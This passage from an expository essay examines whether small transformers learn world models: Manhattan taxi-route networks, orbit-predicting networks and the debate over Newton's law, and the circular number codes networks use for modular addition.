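If the network gives "east" a probability of only 0.4% after the second route, the pair fails. The compression score is the share of pairs that pass.

Two taxis illustrate the distinction measures. One has gone north from C and is now at A, and the other has gone north from D and is now at B. The only legal move from either place is south, so checking the next move can't distinguish them. But "south, east" is legal from A and not from B. The only other continuation of up to five moves that is legal from A but not from B is "south, north, south, east".

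Suppose the network allows "south, east" only after the route to A, which is correct, but allows the longer continuation after both routes. Suppose it also allows "north" and "east" after the route to A alone, although neither place has such a street. It has then found one of the two real differences, and only one of the three differences it makes is real:

distinction recall = 1/2

distinction precision = 1/3

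The results for Manhattan were much worse than the usual measures suggested.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network's compression score needs careful interpretation because the test is strict. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 moves. If each move had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a mismatch, a pair would pass only about 9% of the time (0.999²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09). When Vafa and colleagues compared continuations of a single move, the same network scored 100%.

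The results also depend on the 1% threshold. Lowering it to 0.01% raised the random-walk network's compression to 0.79 and left distinction precision at 1.00 and recall at 0.97, while none of the shortest-paths network's scores rose above 0.36. At 0.01%, the random-walk network comes fairly close to a perfect map and the other two don't, although Vafa and colleagues are literally correct in concluding that every network is incoherent at every threshold they tried. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* avoids such thresholds by testing networks with adversarial sequences, which are meant to provoke errors.

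### The streets that don't exist

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They fixed the intersections at their real positions, took routes that the network had generated for 6,400 pairs of places, and followed each along real streets for as long as possible. When a route called for a street that doesn't exist, they added one, at most half a mile long, to whichever nearby intersection let the route continue longest.

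The map recovered from the random-walk network contains streets labelled north-west that run east, and many that would need flyovers to cross other streets. To test whether occasional slips with a good map could produce this, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* also draws a map from correct routes, with moves changed at random in the same proportion of routes as the network got wrong. That map had far fewer false streets. The paper infers that the network's errors came from an incoherent map, not from occasional slips in using a good one.

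The comparison excludes only random errors. Even a network with a perfect map would make errors that follow a pattern if it sometimes confused one intersection with another, because it would make moves that are legal at the other intersection rather than the actual one, and might go on doing so for several turns.

### Forced detours

In the last test, the researchers replaced the network's choice at each move, with a fixed probability, by a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table shows the percentage of rides that were still valid.

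| Training data | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When they instead forced the legal turn that the network rated least likely, the random-walk network completed 93% of rides at the 50% rate and 51% at the 75% rate. The other two networks again completed almost no rides at rates of 10% or higher.

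The shortest-paths network is even more fragile than its 69% success rate makes it look. Its rides have about 38 moves, so when each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, only about a third of rides contain a replaced move (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32). About a third of the rides failed, so a single unexpected turn was apparently enough to ruin most of the rides in which one occurred.

The random-walk network had far more weights and more varied data than the shortest-paths network, but size doesn't explain its advantage. The noisy-shortest-paths network was just as large and processed more text in total, because it went through its smaller dataset five times.

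Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, suggest why the kind of route matters. They trained small transformers on a million four-by-four grids with randomly named squares, one to continue random walks and another to find shortest paths. They then erased the activations for past directions at each layer in turn and tested whether the network could still do its task. Erasing them from the eighth of its 12 layers onwards did not harm the random-walk network, which had apparently combined them into a record of position by then. The shortest-path network depended on them throughout, and further training with random walks as context made it generalise better but did not remove the dependence. The two networks differed in task as well as data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routes.

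MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* presented the work to the public under a title about generative AI in general. The taxi networks do one narrow task, so they can't support a claim that broad. But Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a version of the compression measure. Both results come from models that are now old.

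### Inside the random-walk network

All these tests use only a network's outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, point out that outputs don't reveal whether a network has a bad map or loses its place on a good one. They examined the activations of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk network.

Researchers averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. Comparing new activations with these averages at layer 18 identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time. To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers edited its activations when the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different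 turn. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn for the false position. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when they used the directions of random intersections.

They also found evidence of streets. They injected the direction for one intersection, supplied a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. In 76.6% of cases, it was the direction for the intersection that the move leads to.

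The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in the activations that encode which way the destination lies. When they removed it, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. Making legal moves and heading toward the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network's activations.

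They attribute the failures to the layer's limited size. It has only 1,600 activations, so 4,516 directions can't all be at right angles, and each is on average only 48° from its nearest neighbour. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can be stronger, and the network then favours moves that are legal there. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so many of these errors still lead to legal moves.

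The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the states in the training data. The reconstructed map was based on rides whose origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart instead of the usual nine. In rides like those, 5.4% of the states were of this kind, and 57% of the rides that left the map did so from one of them. Repeated detours put the taxi in similar situations.

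The same problem lowers the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection, so the failures came from errors made later, on the way to the destination. When they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, compression was 0.98 for destinations at most four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away.

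When they applied their methods to all three of the original networks, the other two looked very different.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections for which changing the position worked in most cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly for a given move | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
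| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Rides completed with the least likely turn forced at a rate of 75% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues' verdict therefore seems right for the two networks trained on shortest paths, which track direction fairly well but have little of a map. It is wrong, or at least misleading, for the random-walk network. Their probes could not have revealed this difference, because they scored above 90% on all three networks. In a separate experiment on the shortest-paths network, a probe read the taxi's position more accurately than the averages did (92% versus 54%), but editing along the probe's directions changed the position less often (21% versus 36%). The best directions for reading a property may not be the ones the network uses.

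### A wider test of success or a test of structure

All three networks succeed on ordinary rides. When one move in ten is a detour, only the random-walk network still succeeds, and when three in four are detours, it too fails on a substantial share of rides. Anyone who judges a map by success has to decide, independently of the scores, which rides count. A taxi company would certainly include detours. On Shea's account, however, a network's history determines its task. Training never rewarded the shortest-paths network for recovering from a wrong turn, so by that standard its sharp drop in success on rides with detours isn't clearly a failure at its own task.

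Vafa and colleagues' measures also test success, though they are very demanding. Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered the map if, after any route, it allows exactly the legal continuations. They prove that this is equivalent to allowing exactly the legal next moves after every possible route. This theorem concerns only the network's outputs, unlike theorems that derive an internal model from competence.

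The detour result alone therefore favours a wider test of success. It would favour a structural account if an internal match explained which rides succeed. Of the three original networks, the one with the map also handles detours, but three is a small sample. A good map is also not enough to ensure success on detours. A smaller random-walk network, trained for longer, had a similar internal map but completed 77.5% of the detour rides, compared with 63.1% for the large random-walk network, mainly because it lost track of its position less often.

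Interventions on the errors are more informative. In the worst kind of failure, the signal for the true intersection had typically fallen to less than half its usual strength, and restoring it removed 75% of the probability that the network gave to illegal moves. Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the share of completed detour rides from 63% to 72%. These interventions corrected errors that the network had made by itself, which researchers had not done for Othello-GPT. The errors are also good candidates for misrepresentation, because the activations indicate one intersection while the taxi is at another, and the illegal moves would often be legal at the indicated intersection.

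Deflationists, too, have reason to like this result, because the researchers worked out what to repair by describing the fault as the network losing track of its position rather than having a bad map. They had to supply the true position from outside, so the repair helped them understand the network more than it would help anyone use it.

Beckmann and colleagues say that the network meets two conditions from the philosophical literature, structural isomorphism and exploitation. They support the second with their experiment on changing the taxi's position. But that experiment changes one state at a time, so it shows that the network uses its record of position, but not that it uses relations among such records, as Shea requires.

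Their work contains better evidence for this. When they erased the record of past positions on rides of about 30 moves, accuracy in reading the taxi's current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the record of past moves had little effect. The network apparently computes the taxi's current position from its recent ones. The internal relation, R, would then hold between two directions when the first, together with a move, produces the second, and S would hold between two intersections when a street leads from one to the other. This is similar to how a rat's place cells activate one another in the order of a route.

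The evidence is weaker for the smaller random-walk networks, which navigate better than the large one. Injecting an intersection and a move into them put the correct next intersection among the top five in at most 40% of cases, compared with 93% in the large network. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that their artificial set-up suits the smaller networks badly because it supplies only one past position. A more decisive experiment would alter a single internal transition and check whether navigation then fails only at the corresponding street.

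The network's directions also match Manhattan's geography. A linear function predicts latitude and longitude from them with an R² of 0.99, against about 0.5 for an untrained network. Nobody has shown that the network uses this match, so on Shea's account it would not yet count towards content.

### Training a network to keep its place

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the fault by changing how the transformer is trained. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, they note that a transformer can look back at every earlier move, so nothing forces it to keep a compact record of the current position. They added a second training objective, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next move. This encourages the current activations to contain everything needed to continue the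 route.

The training data were random walks. The compression score was 0.71, against 0.65 for a network trained in the ordinary way, and the share of valid rides with 75% random detours was 95%, against 85%. The reconstructed map had only scattered false streets. Another method, predicting several moves at once, also reached 95% but had a compression score of 0.64, so a network can evidently cope with detours without scoring well on compression.

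Beckmann and colleagues later found that they could read the correct next intersection from the network with the extra objective in 94.8% of cases, compared with 81.9% for the same design without it. But when they forced the least likely turns, the network with the objective completed only one percentage point more of its rides than the one without.

Repair is harder when the data contains only shortest paths. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, combined the prediction of several moves with a similar constraint on activations. For pairs of routes that reach the same place and share a destination, the similarity between the network's activations rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, and the share of rides that were valid with 1% detours rose only from 69% to 73%.

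This matters for attempts to apply the two measures inside a network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) defines an internal version of compression for two prompts that lead to the same state, where N and N′ are the sets of neurons that each one activates:

compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

A score of 1 means that the prompts activate exactly the same neurons. Zhong and colleagues used another measure of similarity, but their result suggests that activations can become much more alike while the network still continues the two routes differently.

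## Planetary orbits and the law of gravitation

A street map or a game board is a record of how things stand. A law of motion is a more demanding thing to look for in a network, because it also determines what would happen in situations that nobody has recorded. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where they would appear in the sky. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law that also applies to cannonballs and tides:

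F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law or only a way to extend trajectories.

### A network that predicts orbits

The training data consisted of 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and each written as a sequence of positions a week or six months apart. Dividing each axis into 7,000 bins turned the positions into tokens. The trained network, which has 109 million weights, predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

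The simulation left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another. It computed each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's description therefore fits these data exactly, and the network never had to predict a path for which Newton's law would have been more accurate.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of the patterns that fit its data over others. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learner outperforms another on average over all possible patterns, so a learner that does well on some patterns must favour them. Vafa and colleagues try to find out which patterns a trained network favours by training it on a new task with very few examples.

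Vafa's simplest case, in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), is a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. If it starts on the first pad, "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on the second. Let x be a sequence of calls and φ(x) the pad where the frog ends up, which is the state in the proposed world model. The probe then works as follows:

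1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Make a small dataset D of sequences, each with the label of its final pad.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on D, and write m_D(x) for the label it then predicts for x.
4. Have it label sequences that are not in D.
5. Repeat with many datasets, and count how often two sequences get the same label.

This gives two measures:

respecting state = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

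distinguishing state = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Suppose two sequences that end on the second pad get the same label in 80 of 100 runs, while two that end on different pads get the same label in 60. The first measure is the share of runs in which the labels match for the same pad, 0.8, and the second is the share in which they differ for different pads, 0.4. A network that relied only on the pads would score 1 and about 0.5, because random labels for different pads match half the time. Both measures are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect on both.

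With five pads, every network made only legal moves, but a transformer scored just 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The state of an orbit consists of six numbers: the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun, and the two masses. Since these vary continuously, the researchers replaced the random labels with linear functions of the state, and they compared predictions by degree:

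similarity(x, x′) = −E_D[ (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² ]

where E_D is the average over datasets. They calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. If the network generalises by state, pairs of inputs that are similar for the oracle should be equally similar for the network. After fine-tuning on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, they weren't. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same one.

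### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict force directly. They used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 systems of one sun and one planet. They then applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time. The network's gave the following, where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the sun's:

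| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The paper calls the samples galaxies and concludes that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each. But each sample was a random selection of 1,000 predictions from the same fine-tuned network on the same test set, so a single complicated function could have produced all five formulas. The formulas suggest this. In the simulation a planet has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which makes the second formula nearly constant, while the third and fourth rise and fall with tiny changes in m₁. A program searching for a simple pattern where none exists might well return formulas like these. The results are good evidence that the fine-tuned network had no simple law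 of force, but weaker evidence that it had five different ones.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the planet's mass, m₁. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a sun, so the network couldn't work out m₁ from the path. The researchers partly compensated by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data, leaving only the distance to vary. The solar-system test avoids the problem because they rescaled the forces within each orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths reveal the masses, and symbolic regression still gave a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The negative result therefore doesn't depend on the mass being hidden.

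### The same task for large language models

Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the force task to three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, and the model had to predict the force at the other times. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the predictions were poor.

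Newer models have superseded all three, so this result doesn't show what current ones can do. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, several of them newer, on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as forces that change over time or invisible particles. Each model chose its own experiments, received the resulting trajectories, and then submitted a written explanation and a program that predicted the motion. Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds within five attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 36%, though these models have successors too. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions on average but passed fewer worlds, because a pass also required a good explanation, which another language model graded. The experiment measures what a model can work out with time and tools, and provides no direct evidence about its activations.

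Some readers drew conclusions that go well beyond the 2025 paper. *Harvard and MIT Study*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, concluded that AI models are "inherently ill-equipped" to encode such laws. It also objects that the orbit network is about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models and might fail where they succeed, which is a good reason not to draw that conclusion.

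### Whether adaptation destroys what it is meant to measure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the orbit network seemed to have learned nothing about force because fine-tuning changes the weights of the network being tested. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits and tried several methods of extracting the force from it. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the transformer's training data.

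| Method | Average error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network's activations | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

They then looked for what fine-tuning had changed. Activations in the deeper layers no longer resembled the original ones. Among the neurons that had changed most, the best correlation with a planet's speed or its distance from the sun fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave a formula with a 1/r² term plus a leftover term. This formula isn't Newton's law, but it is closer to it than any formula in the 2025 paper.

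Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite error. Internò and colleagues examined networks that had been trained on simulated supernovae but predicted the explosions badly. A linear probe for energy had an error of 140%, as expected of a network that hadn't learned the physics. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%, because the network learned the new task from the new data.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) independently supports the general point. It reports that fine-tuning all of a small network's weights distorted the features it had learned earlier, and that training the output layer first reduced the distortion.

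It is less clear that this explains the original failure. Internò and colleagues blame narrow data. Every sun in their fine-tuning set had the same mass, so the network could lose information it needed elsewhere without doing worse on that set. That matches the test on our own solar system. But Vafa and colleagues describe a larger test in which the suns ranged from half to five times the mass of ours, and the network still didn't yield Newton's law. The probe's success also needs a stronger control, because the main comparison is with raw positions rather than an untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the observer-effect paper, later showed that random features can be enough for an accurate linear probe.

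The two teams are also testing different things. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model, a model that people adapt to many tasks, as a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a way of making predictions, so fine-tuning is part of what they are testing. If fine-tuning erases speed and distance, then the system as people would use it doesn't generalise by Newtonian state, whatever its activations contained beforehand. Internò and colleagues want to know what the first stage of training put into the network, and fine-tuning is a poor way to find out. Neither experiment shows whether the original network used the force to predict orbits. Testing that would require changing the activations that the probe reads.

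### From ellipses to forces

Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network that recovered the law of gravitation after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same result from an ordinary transformer with weaker assumptions.

They first examined the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, which carries no information about which bins are neighbours. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its vector had an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blur. A network can't calculate distances, or the forces that depend on them, without accurate positions.

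Liu and colleagues therefore used the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use, and trained linear probes for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse.

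| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction. Let r(t) now stand for the planet's position at time t, and Δt for the time between observations. Then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In the data, Δt was 0.2 and the acceleration at distance 1 was also 1. If a planet's horizontal coordinate goes from 0.90 to 1.00 as it crosses the horizontal axis, a straight line would take it to 1.10. Gravity subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so the prediction is 1.06. To fit an ellipse, by contrast, a network needs many points.

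The equation also gives a reason for caution. Rearranged, it makes the acceleration a weighted sum of the two positions that the network receives and the one that it predicts:

a(t) ≈ [ r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt) ] / Δt²

A linear probe could therefore recover much of the force from any network that carried those three positions, even if the network had computed the third in some other way. The approximation is rough when a planet moves fast, and it doesn't explain why force was harder to read from the network with 100 positions, so it probably isn't the full explanation. But the force is much less hidden here than the disc colours were in lists of Othello moves.

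The two replies also differ in their standards. Liu and colleagues treat an R² of about 0.9 as a partial trace of force in a network that really works with ellipses. Internò and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.91 (an R² of about 0.83) as evidence that a network has internalised the physics.

The network with 100 positions matched the law of gravitation less closely but predicted orbits more accurately, apparently because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would do better far outside its training data.

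The orbit studies relied on probes alone. Researchers could also change the activations from which a probe decodes force and check whether the predicted path bends by the right amount, or change those from which it decodes the ellipse and check whether the planet moves onto the new curve. Such experiments are feasible. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes large networks trained on physical simulations in which researchers could add or remove swirling motion in a predicted flow by adding or subtracting a single direction in the activations.

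### Why Newton's description is better

Kepler and Newton both described the same orbits accurately. On Jacob Andreas's scale of models, Kepler's ellipses correspond to an orrery and Newton's law to a simulator. Vafa similarly says in the interview with MIT that the two models did equally well on one task but that Newton's ideas could "generalize to new tasks".

A deflationist can say that astronomers should prefer Newton's law because it supports far more inferences, but force may not be the better gloss for a network that predicts orbits. For the network with 100 positions, "it fits an ellipse" is probably more useful. If a passing star knocked a planet onto a new orbit halfway through a sequence, someone who thought the network calculated forces would expect it to adjust almost at once, while someone who thought it fitted one ellipse to all the earlier positions would expect its predictions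 to be wrong for a while.

A deflationist has more difficulty explaining why Newton's law is so much more useful. A structuralist can answer that the quantities in the law depend on one another as they do in nature, including where paths aren't ellipses. A deflationist can accept this answer, since Egan and Suárez both leave room for structure in an explanation. But she then needs structure to explain why one description is more useful than another, even if she doesn't need it to say what makes something a representation.

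### What transfer to new tasks measures

Transfer is measured by how well a network performs on new tasks, but someone has to choose those tasks because no learner transfers well to everything. The inductive bias probe uses only tasks that depend on the state in the proposed world model, so its standard of success rests on a claim about structure. A network that does badly on functions of Newton's state might do well on functions of Kepler's, such as how elongated an orbit is or how long the planet takes to complete it. Running the same probe with those quantities would show whether the orbit network generalises according to Kepler's model or has no consistent way of generalising.

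The choice of tasks also affects whose success is being measured. Training rewarded the orbit network only for extending trajectories, so on Shea's account its failure to predict forces is a failure for people who hoped to use the network for physics, but not a failure at its own task. Those people have some reason to take the probe seriously, because among Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks, the ones that did better on the probe also tended to answer new questions about the board more accurately, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96.

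Transfer can also reveal structural differences between networks that all succeed at the original task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares small networks that had all learned to add but had organised the computation differently. One then learned subtraction in 652 passes through the training data. Another took 1,480, slightly longer than a new network, which took 1,410. When the researchers removed some components from the faster network, it added as accurately as before but needed 1,204 passes to learn subtraction, so most of its advantage came from parts that it didn't need for addition. On a different operation, every network that had learned addition was slower than a new one. Transfer therefore depends on how well a network's structure suits the new task, so a poor result on one task is weak evidence that the network has no useful structure.

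## Addition and the circular number codes behind it

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can check a network on all of them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a single-layer transformer does these sums. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

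### Numbers as angles

The network adds numbers in three steps:

1. Place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). The angle w is k/113 of a full turn, for some whole number k.
2. Combine the two points to get the point for the sum:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

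On an ordinary clock with 12 hours, w is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1). The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the angle for 1. Subtracting 12 from 13 takes no separate step, because 390° and 30° are the same point on the circle.

The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. When k is 14, eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. On the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the wrong one scores 1.4.

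To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the network's loss, which is lower when its predictions are better. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much higher. The ten directions in the table carry the sine and cosine of the sum for each circle.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 70% lower |
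| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 50% lower |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27, worse than guessing |

The network built this mechanism before the jump, between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while it was still doing badly on new sums. Over that period, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the sums it had trained on, so it was already using the circles there. Its accuracy on new sums rose only when it shed the answers it had memorised. Judging the network by its test score would therefore have missed this structure for thousands of passes.

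Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say that a model has "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. In this network, memorisation and the circuit coexisted for most of the time before the jump. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that an image generator trained to do sums with pictures uses the same trigonometric identities, so the mechanism isn't limited to transformers that output numbers.

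### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also use circles to add in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59. They concluded that the standard kind adds angles as described above, and called this procedure the clock. The other kind always pays equal attention to both numbers, which makes it hard to multiply one by the other. It follows a procedure they called the pizza:

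1. Take the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle.
2. Find the line through the centre that the midpoint is on. Pairs with the same sum share a line.
3. Give the answer that belongs to that line.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15° and the midpoint of 4 and 9 is at 195°, directly opposite. Both are on the line for 1, which is the right answer to both sums. The pizza fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The scores show the same weakness:

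clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles largely solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and the clock network got them all right. For each circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for about 75%.

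Both networks learn the task, and because there are only 3,481 sums, nobody can set them an unfamiliar problem, as Vafa and colleagues did with taxi detours. Judging the networks only by their right answers therefore doesn't distinguish the clock from the pizza. The standard could also include how well a network works after damage, but nobody would think of removing circles one at a time without already suspecting that there were circles. The difference does affect the investigator's success, because someone who knows that a network uses the pizza can predict which sums it will get wrong after losing a circle.

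Both networks arrange the numbers in circles, so a structural match doesn't distinguish them either. They differ in how they use the arrangement, and Shea's exploitation condition concerns that use.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute how much the clock and pizza networks differ. They re-examined networks that Zhong's team had released and found that the inputs to the neurons formed a disc in both, as the pizza's midpoints do. They conclude that the clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. The shared disc is strong evidence about one stage of the computation, but later stages could still process it differently.

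McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that clock and pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate supported by all the circles. For example, the circle with k = 14 can hardly separate answers that are 8 apart, but other circles can. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Whether the two networks do the same thing therefore depends on how detailed the comparison is.

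### A helix in language models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model also needs to keep track of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three fairly small models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In all three, the activations for a number a roughly fit a straight line combined with four circles:

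activations ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here C is a matrix that places these nine values in the model's activation space, and T is how far one counts before returning to the same point on a circle. The number 37 is seven tenths of the way round the circle with T = 10, at the same point as 7 and 87. It is also halfway round the circle with T = 2, like every odd number. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalised helix.

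They tested it by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replaced the changed number's activations with a reconstruction of the original number's. The table shows how much each reconstruction raised the score of the original answer.

| What they inserted | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The original activations | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
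| The directions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial curve | 3.09 |

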